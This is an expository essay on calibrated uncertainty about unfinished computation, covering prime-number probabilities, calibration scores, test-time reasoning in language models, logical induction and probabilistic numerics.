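# Calibrated uncertainty about unfinished computation, and when an AI should think longer

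## Uncertainty that more thinking could remove

Computational uncertainty is uncertainty about a result that follows from what a system already knows but that the system has not yet computed. It arises in mathematics, where a theorem follows from the axioms before anyone proves it, and in numerical software that stops a long calculation early. It also arises in language models, which often get a hard problem right only after producing pages of working. Uncertainty about whether a mathematical or logical statement is true is usually called logical uncertainty.

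Whether 1,000,000,000,039 is prime depends only on its digits. Someone who has only glanced at the number can still give a reasonable probability that it is prime, because about one in ln n numbers near a large number n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Gauss noticed this pattern in tables as a boy, and mathematicians proved it in 1896, as Zagier recounts in *The First 50 Million Prime Numbers*. The natural logarithm of 10^12 is about 27.6, so the starting probability is 1/27.6, or about 3.6%.

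The last digit is 9, so the number is odd. Half the nearby numbers are even and none of those is prime, so primes are twice as dense among the odd numbers, and the probability rises to 7.2%. The same argument works for any small prime p. One in every p numbers is a multiple of p, and discarding those multiples leaves a fraction (p−1)/p of the numbers, including all the primes, so the probability is multiplied by p/(p−1). Ruling out 3 as a divisor multiplies it by 3/2 and ruling out 5 multiplies it by 5/4, which brings it to 13.6%. The gains shrink for larger primes, and ruling out 97 multiplies the probability by only about 1.01. Ruling out all twenty-five primes below 100 multiplies the starting probability by 8.3, which brings it to about 30%.

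A full test takes the probability to 0 or 1. One way is to divide the number by every prime up to its square root, in this case the 78,498 primes below a million. The Miller–Rabin test is much faster. It uses an auxiliary number, the "base", to check an arithmetic property that holds for every base if the number is prime, but for at most a quarter of the bases if it is composite. By Bayes' rule, passing with one random base raises the probability from 30% to at least 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × ¼), or 63%. For numbers of this size, passing with the five bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 proves that the number is prime. This number is prime, and the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Smallest n-digit prime* lists it as the smallest with thirteen digits.

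Applied to all the primes up to a million, the multiplication rule gives about an 89% chance that the number is prime, although a number that survives all those divisions is certainly prime. The rule treats divisibility by different primes as independent, which is nearly right for small primes but wrong for large ones. For instance, a number this close to 10^12 cannot have three prime factors above 10,000. A Dartmouth chapter on primes and chance presents an attempted proof of the prime number theorem from such divisibility chances as a warning that these arguments easily mislead. Serious prime hunters check their formulas against experience. *GIMPS chances of finding a prime number*, a page about the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, raises a candidate's odds as the search for small factors fails to find any, much as the multiplication rule does, and then applies a constant that has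 given accurate results over many trials.

### Chance, missing evidence and missing computation

Machine learning texts usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. "Aleatoric" uncertainty is the kind that no additional information can reduce, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the coin flip as its prototype. "Epistemic" uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of language models, applies the same split and gives more data as the usual remedy for epistemic uncertainty, either through better training examples or better examples in the prompt.

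More data would not reduce uncertainty about 1,000,000,000,039. So it helps to split the second kind of uncertainty into missing evidence and missing computation, which gives three sources when chance is included. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, made this split for a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from scattered measurements and attaches an error bar to each estimate. The exact calculation takes too much computation on large datasets, so practitioners approximate it. Wenger and colleagues proved that for their methods the total uncertainty splits into a part due to finite data and a part due to finite computation. Many everyday questions mix all three sources. Uncertainty about tomorrow's rain comes partly from the atmosphere's instability, partly from places with no weather station, and partly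 from a simulation that had to run on a coarse grid to finish on time.

Thinking longer removes only the third. Suppose someone asks a language model for the birthday of an obscure person whom its training text never mentioned. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, call this an arbitrary fact, meaning one that no general pattern would allow anybody to infer. Their argument follows the path that information has to take. The true answer A can influence the model's final answer R only through the trained model M, since the model consults nothing else while it works. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

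I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If training conveyed nothing about A, the right-hand side is zero, and it stays zero however long the model works. A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into an error rate. With 365 possible dates it guarantees at least 88% wrong answers, and that is a loose bound, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time.

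Zhao and colleagues also ran the experiment on 14 reasoning models (language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer) with no access to search. For most of them, more thinking improved accuracy little or not at all. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and its accuracy barely changed. Some models got worse. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a similar increase in thinking raised the share of wrong answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by 25 percentage points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it thought less. A further comparison shows that the cause was the lack of search. On a benchmark of hard-to-find information, GPT-5 mini with a search tool went from 41.2% to 53.0% correct as its thinking increased. Without the tool, using nearly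 twenty times as many reasoning tokens did not change its accuracy and raised its share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

A model that fails to answer a question may still have learned the fact, though. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model had stored from facts it could recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it. Two of the questions reversed the direction, for example by giving the Boardwalk club and asking which band first played there (Oasis), instead of giving the band and asking for the club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly 30%. Thinking cut that to 11–12%.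 In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not otherwise recalled, and at most a fifth of those that were not stored. Some of the recovered facts that were counted as not stored may be good guesses, or facts that the storage test missed.

When a model has stored a fact but cannot immediately produce it, what it lacks is computation, even though the question looks like pure memory. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), found two mechanisms by which thinking helps recall. The extra tokens give the model room for internal computation whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the wanted one easier to retrieve. This is consistent with the work of Zhao and colleagues, who mostly compared short thinking with long. They note that some thinking can beat none, but that the return on further thinking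 flattens. In practice, it is hard to tell when more thinking would help, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks the fact or only failed to retrieve it.

### Checking a probability for a settled fact

A 30% probability that a number is prime can be well calibrated even if the number is in fact prime. Calibration, the usual standard for such figures, means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the claims given 70% are true. A single settled fact has no frequency, so checking calibration requires a collection of similar cases. Here the natural collection is the numbers that have survived the same tests. Zagier reports 5,433 primes among the 150,000 numbers just above 10^12, close to the 5,429 predicted by the density formula. That is 3.6% of all the numbers and 7.2% of the odd ones. Removing the numbers divisible by primes below 100 should leave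 about 18,000, including all 5,433 primes, so about 30% of the remaining numbers should be prime. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, a probability for a settled fact means, but the frequency is enough to check it.

So 3.6%, 7.2% and 30% are all calibrated probabilities for the same number, but they are not equally good. Calibration also depends on the collection of questions used to measure it. A model that gives 70% to every answer, and is right on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, is calibrated over an even mix of the two but poorly calibrated on either half.

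Three measures show the differences. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. Expected calibration error is computed by grouping forecasts by stated probability, taking the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share that came true, and averaging those gaps, weighted by group size. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. It is often measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half.

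Suppose ten numbers have survived division by every prime below 100, and three of them are prime.

| Forecaster | Stated probability of being prime | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% for all ten | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Informed | 60% for five, including the three primes; 0% for the rest | 0.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Overconfident | 90% for the same five; 20% for the rest | 0.185 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
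| Full test | 100% for the primes; 0% for the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the constant forecaster, each prime contributes a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49 and each composite 0.3² = 0.09, for an average of 0.21 over the ten numbers. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which number to examine next. The same is true of a language model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer.

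The overconfident forecaster states probabilities above the true rate in both groups, but it still gets a better Brier score than the constant forecaster because the score depends on separation as well as calibration. Its score is the constant forecaster's 0.21, minus 0.09 for sorting the numbers into a richer and a poorer group, plus 0.065 for miscalibration, which comes to 0.185. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can correct the overconfident forecaster by reading its 90% as 60% and its 20% as 0%. Relabelling doesn't help the constant forecaster, which has to do more work on the individual numbers.

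### How a reasoning model does more work

Test-time compute is the computation a trained language model uses to answer a question. A model writes one token at a time, and each token takes roughly one pass through the network, so the length of the text is a fair measure of the work. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before the answer. Because it reads its own text as it writes, it can use the results of earlier steps in later ones. Developers let users set the amount of computation through an effort level or a token budget. With open models, researchers sometimes use a cruder method, appending the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Zhao and colleagues did this with some of their open models.

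Another way to use the same tokens is to draw several answers independently and take the most common one. Whether this helps depends on the pass rate, the probability that a given model solves a given problem in one independent attempt. If the pass rate is 60% and all wrong attempts give the same answer, a majority vote among five is right 68% of the time. If the pass rate is 40%, the vote is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general statistical point that more samples reduce the variation between attempts but may not reduce an error that the attempts share.

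A model can also revise a draft by looking for mistakes, but later steps tend to build on an early error and stay consistent with it. Cai and colleagues cite findings that models may fail to correct themselves without reliable outside feedback. A verifier, a program or model that checks whether a proposed answer is right, can provide that feedback on the finished answer or on each step. Checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding one. Finding a factor of 1,000,000,000,001 by hand takes a while, but one division confirms that 73 is a factor. If each of five attempts has a 40% chance of being correct, a perfect verifier yields a correct, confirmed answer 92% of the time, compared with 32% for the vote. Verifiers for most real questions are imperfect, and a verifier that is itself a language model may make the same mistakes as the solver.

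All of this takes time and money, and much of it changes nothing, because the first answer was already right or because no amount of work would have corrected it. A system partway through a problem therefore has to decide what probability to assign now, given only the work done so far, and whether to compute more. The second decision depends on that probability, on what further work is likely to reveal, and on how much time and money that work would take.

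## Probabilities for mathematical facts nobody has worked out yet

The digit in the 10^100th decimal place of π has a definite value, but nobody knows it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks readers for that digit and guesses that most will give each possibility a probability of about one in ten. That probability seems right, because each digit makes up about a tenth of those computed so far, and no known method can feasibly compute a digit that far out.

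Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 7", because in standard logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. So a reasoner who follows the theory must be as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not 7, the same reasoning forces the probability to 0. The theory permits only 0 and 1, and the only way to find out which is to compute the digit. Philosophers call this requirement to be certain of every logical truth "logical omniscience".

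Leonard Savage, who gave the theory of personal probability (probability as a person's degree of belief) its best-known axioms, raised the problem himself in 1967. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be changed to allow for that cost, and suspected that changing it this way would lead to a paradox. Bruno de Finetti, whose betting argument is one of the theory's main supports, also seems not to have wanted it to require omniscience. In a 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* quotes, he wrote that a person can be uncertain about a result they could compute with effort they are unwilling or unable to make.

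### The sure-loss argument

De Finetti's argument, usually called the Dutch book argument, tries to show that anyone who breaks the rules of probability can be led into a certain loss. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets out its structure, which comes to four premises:

1. A person who gives a claim probability p should be willing to pay any price below p × S for a bet that pays S if the claim is true, and to sell the bet at any price above p × S. Someone who is 70% confident of rain should pay $6.49 for a $10 bet on rain.
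2. If a person's probabilities commit them to several bets, those probabilities are only as rational as the whole set of bets.
3. It is irrational to accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible world, since refusing them all would have been better.
4. The possible worlds that count are the logically possible ones.

Suppose someone gives each possible value of the 10^100th digit a probability of 10%, and the digit is in fact 3. This person will pay 90 cents for a bet that pays $10 if the digit is 7. Because the digit is 3 in every logically possible world, they lose 90 cents in all of them. They will also sell, for $1.10, a bet that pays $10 if the digit is 3, and so lose $8.90 in every logically possible world. By the four premises, assigning 10% was irrational.

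But a bookmaker would need to know the digit to exploit this person deliberately. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the bettor doesn't can guarantee that the bettor loses money.

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, online edition 2012) starts from Savage's bet on π. His solution, as Pettigrew reconstructs it, keeps the first three premises and rejects the fourth. The worlds that count are those the person has not yet ruled out, by observation, reasoning or any other means, which Hacking calls personally possible. Pettigrew defends the change by arguing that if only the actual world counted, anyone who chose an option that turned out worse than another would be irrational. That would confuse being rational with being right. A person who has not reasoned far enough to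 exclude a world is in the same position as a person who has not seen the evidence against it.

The bettor on π now has ten personally possible worlds, one for each digit. Giving each digit 10% is safe, because no set of bets at those odds loses in all ten worlds. The weaker standard still rules out many other assignments. Suppose the bettor gives 20% to the digit 7 and 10% to each of the other nine. The probabilities add up to 110%, so the bettor will pay almost $11 for ten bets that together return exactly $10.

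Pettigrew gives a parallel argument based on accuracy instead of betting. The bettor whose probabilities total 110% could subtract one percentage point from each digit's probability. The sum of the squared errors would then fall from 0.730 to 0.729 if the digit is a 7, and from 0.930 to 0.929 if it is anything else. The corrected probabilities are more accurate in all ten cases, so the bettor can tell that they are better without knowing the digit.

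### Counting an implication only once someone has seen it

The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a similar relaxation in 1950, and later called such probabilities "dynamic probability". In his version, the rule that a statement cannot be more probable than anything it implies applies only once the person has seen the implication. A probability can then change through thought alone. In chess, one of his examples, the rules and the position determine who wins with perfect play, but the probability a player assigns to winning still changes as the analysis goes deeper. The rise from 3.6% to 30% in the probability that 1,000,000,000,039 is prime was the same kind of change.

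Pettigrew's framework shows precisely how each discovery restricts a person's probabilities. Suppose a person has probabilities for three sentences, A, B and C, and hasn't yet noticed that C means "A or B". All eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, and any three probabilities are allowed, even a lower one for C than for A. Noticing what C means rules out four of the combinations. The probability of C must then be at least as high as that of A and that of B, and no higher than their sum. If the person later works out that A and B cannot both be true, that rules out one more combination, and the probability of C must equal the sum.

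Instead of this kind of repair, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), prefer to keep the full standard and measure how far a person falls short of it by the size of the sure loss relative to the stakes. An unnoticed implication is then still an error, though perhaps a small one, whereas Hacking's approach excuses it. But the bettor on π cannot use this measure, because working out how large a sure loss the 10% allows would require knowing the digit.

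A more common complaint is that Hacking's standard rewards laziness, since a person who never reasons never rules anything out and so never breaks a rule. Pettigrew replies that such a person is still open to criticism whenever the expected benefit of working something out outweighs the effort. This explains why a logic teacher who doubts a textbook law is irrational, while a first-year student with the same doubt may not be. It also explains why a being that could reason without effort ought to know all of logic but need not know every fact about the world, since observation would still take effort.

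Pettigrew also considers whether the theory could still require omniscience. A sentence might be true in all of a person's remaining worlds without the person realising it, and the theory would still require certainty. He answers that this can't happen, because only the person's own thinking can rule out a world, and nobody excludes the last world in which a sentence is false without noticing. This is convincing when one piece of reasoning settles the matter, but less so when the sentence depends on many things the person worked out separately.

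Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, concentrates on cases like that of a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew how the bishop moves and every other relevant fact, so would learn nothing new from an explanation of the mistake. Schwarz asks what impossible world the player could have believed in, since the player hardly thought that the bishop could not move. The player had the information but failed to access it. An older idea, that the mind keeps its information in separate fragments, comes closer, but Schwarz thinks it is still too crude, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. He offers no replacement and is not sure that a simple one exists.

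Schwarz's description matches what Calderon and colleagues found in language models, which often store a fact that they cannot recall without thinking. His objection to Hacking's standard matters less for a digit of π, because the ten possibilities are easy to state and nobody needs to believe that impossible worlds are real. A bigger gap is that none of these proposals favours giving each digit 10%. A bettor who gives 91% to the digit 7 and 1% to each of the others also has probabilities that add up to 100%, and so avoids a sure loss in the ten worlds. Criticising that bettor requires a rule about what to believe before one discovers the relevant implications.

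### Mathematical statements as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed such a rule. The rule also rests on a betting argument, but one in which the bookmaker has limited computing power. They describe the betting as a market that runs for infinitely many days.

Every statement in a formal language has a share, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The statements can be about numbers or about what a given program will output. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every statement. The price of a statement φ, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for it. A slow process of deduction also outputs theorems over time. In the standard example, by day n it has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.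 The reasoner's task is to set accurate prices before the proofs appear.

Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is a program that takes the day and the history of prices and produces a list of orders. It has to be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. One day's trading might look like this:

| Statement | Price | Order |
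|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) | 98 cents | sell 1 |

The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the orders cost $2.47. The four shares in 1 + 1 = 2 are worth $4. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 and ends up 53 cents ahead, and if it is false the trader ends up $1.53 ahead.

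Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by valuing its holdings each day in every world that is still open. Such a world is any assignment of true and false to statements that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Many of these worlds are impossible, but nobody has yet found the contradiction in them, much as with Hacking's personally possible worlds. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days and all open worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means it makes unlimited profit while risking a bounded amount. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that satisfies it is called a logical inductor.

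Suppose the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the proof appears. After that, each purchase is certain to gain 50 cents, so the market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares together are worth at least $10 in every open world.

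Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute prices that satisfy the criterion. Each day the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, each on a budget, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then looks for prices at which this trader can make essentially no profit. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a share in a sentence that means "my price today is below 50 cents" is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents, so everyone should buy, and nothing if its price is 50 cents or more, so everyone should sell. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, which ensures that between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

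### What follows from the criterion

The criterion does lead to 10% for a remote digit of π, under a condition. Take an endless list of statements that a program can write down quickly and that the axioms can each settle eventually. For example, the nth statement could be that the digit of π in position A(n, n) is a 7, where A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the positions are soon far out of reach. Call the list pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of the statements is true, and if no efficient way of selecting statements, even one that uses the market's prices, finds a subsequence with a different fraction. The theorem is that

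Pₙ(φₙ) − p → 0 as n grows,

so the price of the nth statement on the nth day approaches p. If those digits of π really are hard to predict, p is 10%. The reason is roughly that if the price kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time and pay out on only a tenth of them. With its stakes kept small enough to survive bad runs, its profit would grow for ever. The price of each individual statement still moves to 0 or 1 once the digit is known.

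Prices can also reflect a pattern before anyone can check it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists, and it takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows. Running the program on any one input proves the claim for that input, but the run may take a very long time. The theorem is that if a program can quickly list provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect $1, without ever risking more than a dollar. A related theorem is that the day-n prices of the three possible outputs for input n add up to nearly $1 once n is large, even if nobody can yet tell which output is correct.

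The guarantee about calibration is conditional. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a market keeps pricing statements at about 80%, and the share of those statements that are true settles down, it settles at about 80%. Sometimes the share never settles. Suppose questions come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the questions in a cluster have the same answer, which depends on whether a remote digit of π, different for each cluster, is even. The right probability for each question is 50%. Yet after a cluster of a billion true statements, nearly all of the statements given 50% so far have turned out true. A reasoner can look badly calibrated on a large set of questions because only a few of them are independent.

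### Why today's probability should equal the expected later one

Another theorem concerns what a logical inductor expects to believe later. Let m be a later day, chosen in advance as a function of n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)],

where Eₙ is the average expected on day n and the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's probability equals the average of the probabilities that the reasoner might hold after more thought, weighted by how likely each one is. In market terms, if a share costs 50 cents today and traders expect it to cost 60 cents on average next month, they should buy now and sell then. Their buying would push today's price up.

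The prime number example fits this rule. In the table, a person starts out knowing only that a number is near 10^12, or knowing that it has no prime factor below 100.

| Probability now | Computation | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | See whether the number is even | 50% chance of moving to 7.2%; 50% chance of 0 |
| 3.6% | Divide by all primes below 100 | 12% chance of moving to 30%; 88% chance of 0 |
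| 30% | One Miller–Rabin test that a quarter of composites pass | 47.5% chance of moving to 63%; 52.5% chance of 0 |
| 30% | Full test | 30% chance of moving to 100%; 70% chance of 0 |

In every row, the weighted average of the results equals the probability in the first column. A more powerful computation spreads the possible results further apart but doesn't change their average. Under this rule, a reasoner can still expect the probability to move in a particular direction. Someone about to divide by the primes below 100 should be 88% sure that the probability will fall, but the small chance of a large rise keeps the average unchanged.

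This gives a system a way to check its own confidence without knowing the answer. Suppose it gives a draft solution a 60% chance of being right, but expects that probability to average 75% after an hour of checking. Then it should already be at 75%. Similarly, a system that routinely raises its probability from 60% to 90% has made a mistake, either in its first estimate or in its later updates.

The rule only makes sense for later beliefs that deserve trust. Someone who expects a salesman to talk them into 90% confidence should not begin at 90%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors defer to their own later probabilities in roughly the right way. A logical inductor's present probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its current unconditional probability is low. The precise theorem uses a gradual threshold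 instead of a sharp one, because some sentences refer to those later probabilities. For example, a sentence that amounts to "my probability for this sentence on day m will be below 50%" is certainly false if that probability turns out to be 50% or more, so the inductor is right not to defer in that case.

### What the criterion leaves open

All these theorems concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its probabilities on finitely many days, for instance by setting them all to 0 on day 23. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the probabilities on any particular day. It implies that, over an endless list of digits like the 10^100th digit of π, the probability that each digit is, say, 7 must eventually approach 10%. But it doesn't show that 10% is the right probability for the 10^100th digit today, and it places no useful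 limit on how long the convergence takes.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it has to simulate more and more traders and find prices that defeat all of them together. Garrabrant and colleagues say it uses its resources inefficiently, and they call the whole account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Some quality can be traded for speed. If the criterion only had to hold against traders that run in time proportional to n², for example, the reasoner could compute its prices faster, but it would miss any pattern that takes longer than that to exploit.

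No computable method can end up with logically consistent beliefs and also always have its probability for a true general claim approach 1 as it sees more cases. Logical inductors achieve the consistency but not the convergence to 1. For the program that outputs only 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor's probability that the claim holds for each new input approaches 1. Its probability that the claim holds for all inputs may reach 1 at times, but it converges to a value below 1 because the axioms don't prove the claim.

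The algorithm also doesn't choose what to work on. "Logical Induction" says that it does not "think about what to think about". It assigns a probability to every statement it gets to, and it can't concentrate on the one that matters for a decision or stop when the answer is good enough. Savage wanted a theory that took account of the effort of thinking. Logical induction explains how a digit can reasonably have a probability of 10% before anyone computes it, but it doesn't help the bettor decide whether to compute it.

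### Probably true and soon to be proved

The probability that a conjecture is true is different from a forecast of when someone will prove it, though the two are easy to confuse. Garrabrant and colleagues began their 2016 paper with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that then had a lot of evidence but no proof. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. By then computers had checked trillions of cases, which was a reason to think the hypothesis was true but gave little indication of when it would be proved.

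P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Quanta Magazine*. The complexity theorists Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both believe the answer is no (P ≠ NP). In a blog post of 25 November 2026 about a run of AI results in the field, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Fortnow saw no good approach and repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

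The two can agree completely about P ≠ NP and still disagree this much about the proof. A share in "P ≠ NP" pays out if the statement is true, while a share in "someone proves P ≠ NP by 2031" also depends on how hard the proof is, how fast AI improves and what people choose to work on. Much of that is uncertainty about the world, which no amount of thinking about complexity theory would remove. The second share still can't be worth more than the first, because a correct proof would mean that P ≠ NP is true.

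The rule about expected later belief also connects the two forecasts. Suppose two people each give P ≠ NP a probability of 97%, and neither expects a proof that P = NP. One gives a 30% chance of a proof of P ≠ NP within five years, and the other gives 1%. If a proof appears, both go to 100%. If five years pass without one, the first person should drop to about 95.7%, because the weighted average of the two outcomes must equal 97% (0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 95.7%). The second person should stay at almost exactly 97%.

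## Error bars for unfinished numerical calculations

Logical induction covers every mathematical statement but is far too slow to run. Numerical analysis, the study of how to compute approximate answers to continuous problems, deals with narrower questions, and usable methods exist for some of them. For example, a program can estimate an integral by evaluating the function at only some points, or solve a million equations by improving a guess step by step until it seems good enough. In both cases the input determines the exact answer, and the program reports an approximation.

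Probabilistic numerics treats that exact answer as an unknown quantity, much as a scientist treats the mass of a distant star. The program starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible answers before it has calculated anything. It then treats each intermediate result as data and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior distribution, from which it reports a best estimate with an error bar.

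Ordinary numerical software also estimates its own errors. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, point out that it uses these estimates locally, to decide when to stop or how fine a step to take. The estimates are not probabilities, so the next program in a chain can't make much use of them. Cockayne, Ipsen and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Iterative Methods for Linear Systems*, give an example in which a later calculation uses only a few of the unknowns, and those have converged while the others have not. A bound on the total error would greatly overstate the error in the later result. With a posterior distribution, one can draw a hundred possible solutions, run the later calculation on each, and see how much the results vary.

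The idea is older than computers. *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces it to an 1896 book by Henri Poincaré, who wrote an unknown function as a power series with normally distributed coefficients and asked for its probable value at a new point, given its values at n others. In 1947 John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine studied rounding errors, which depend entirely on the inputs but in such a complicated way that "we best treat them as random variables". Around 1959 Albert Sul'din asked which integration rule would be most accurate on average over a certain family of random functions. The computers of the 1960s were too slow to make much use of the idea. In 1972 Mike Larkin proposed that the calculation should output a whole probability distribution for the integral. Joseph Kadane and a colleague showed in 1985 that the method with the smallest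 average error over a set of problems is the one a Bayesian would choose if the prior matched that set.

### Gaussian processes

An integral depends on the whole function, so a prior for the integral has to be a prior over functions. The usual choice is a Gaussian process.

Suppose two values of an unknown function, f(0.3) and f(0.4), have a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the program calculates that f(0.3) = 2, the expected value of f(0.4) becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A Gaussian process extends this to every point. It is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. We specify it by giving the mean at each point, which is often zero, and the kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance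 between the values at x and x′. Some kernels put nearly all the probability on smooth functions, and others on jagged ones.

Once the program has calculated values y at points X, the value at any other point x has a normal distribution with

mean = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here K is the table of covariances between the evaluated points, and k(x, X) is the row of covariances between them and the new point. With the single value f(0.3) = 2, these formulas give the mean of 1.6 and the variance of 0.36 found above. The variance formula doesn't contain y, so for a given kernel, the width of the error bar depends on where the program evaluated the function but not on the values it found.

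An integral is the limit of weighted sums of function values, and weighted sums of jointly normal quantities are normal, so the integral also has a normal distribution.

### The trapezoid rule with an error bar

Sul'din's random functions were paths of Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller steps. Over a distance d, the path changes by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance σ²d, where σ sets how much the path moves. Changes over separate stretches are independent. The path is continuous but jagged at every scale.

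Suppose a program has evaluated f at 0, h, 2h and so on up to 1. Under this prior, the expected path between two neighbouring points is the straight line joining them. The expected integral is therefore the area under those lines, which is what the trapezoid rule computes. Sul'din proved that no other rule based on the same values has a smaller mean squared error under this prior.

The uncertainty comes from what the path does between the points. At distances s and t into a gap of width h, the deviations from the straight line have covariance σ²(min(s, t) − st/h). Integrating this over both s and t gives the variance of the area between the path and the line:

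σ²(h³/3 − h³/4) = σ²h³/12.

Deviations in different gaps are independent, so their variances add. There are 1/h gaps, which makes the total variance σ²h²/12 and the standard deviation

σh/√12.

If the gaps are unequal, the variance is σ²/12 times the sum of their cubes. Equal gaps minimize that sum, so a program using this prior would choose an even grid before computing any values.

The program still needs a value for σ, and it is natural to fit one to the data. The prior implies that the squared change across a gap averages σ²h, so the estimate of σ² is the average observed squared change divided by h. This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate.

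The integral of eˣ from 0 to 1 is e − 1, or about 1.718282. With ten gaps, the trapezoid rule gives 1.719713, an error of about 0.0014. The squared changes in eˣ across the ten gaps add up to 0.319, which is σ², so σ = 0.565. The stated standard deviation is 0.565 × 0.1/√12, or about 0.016, which is eleven times the actual error, and this ratio grows as the grid gets finer.

| Step h | Actual error | Fitted σ | Stated standard deviation | Stated ÷ actual |
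|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00143 | 0.565 | 0.0163 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000143 | 0.179 | 0.000516 | 36 |
| 0.001 | 0.000000143 | 0.0565 | 0.0000163 | 114 |

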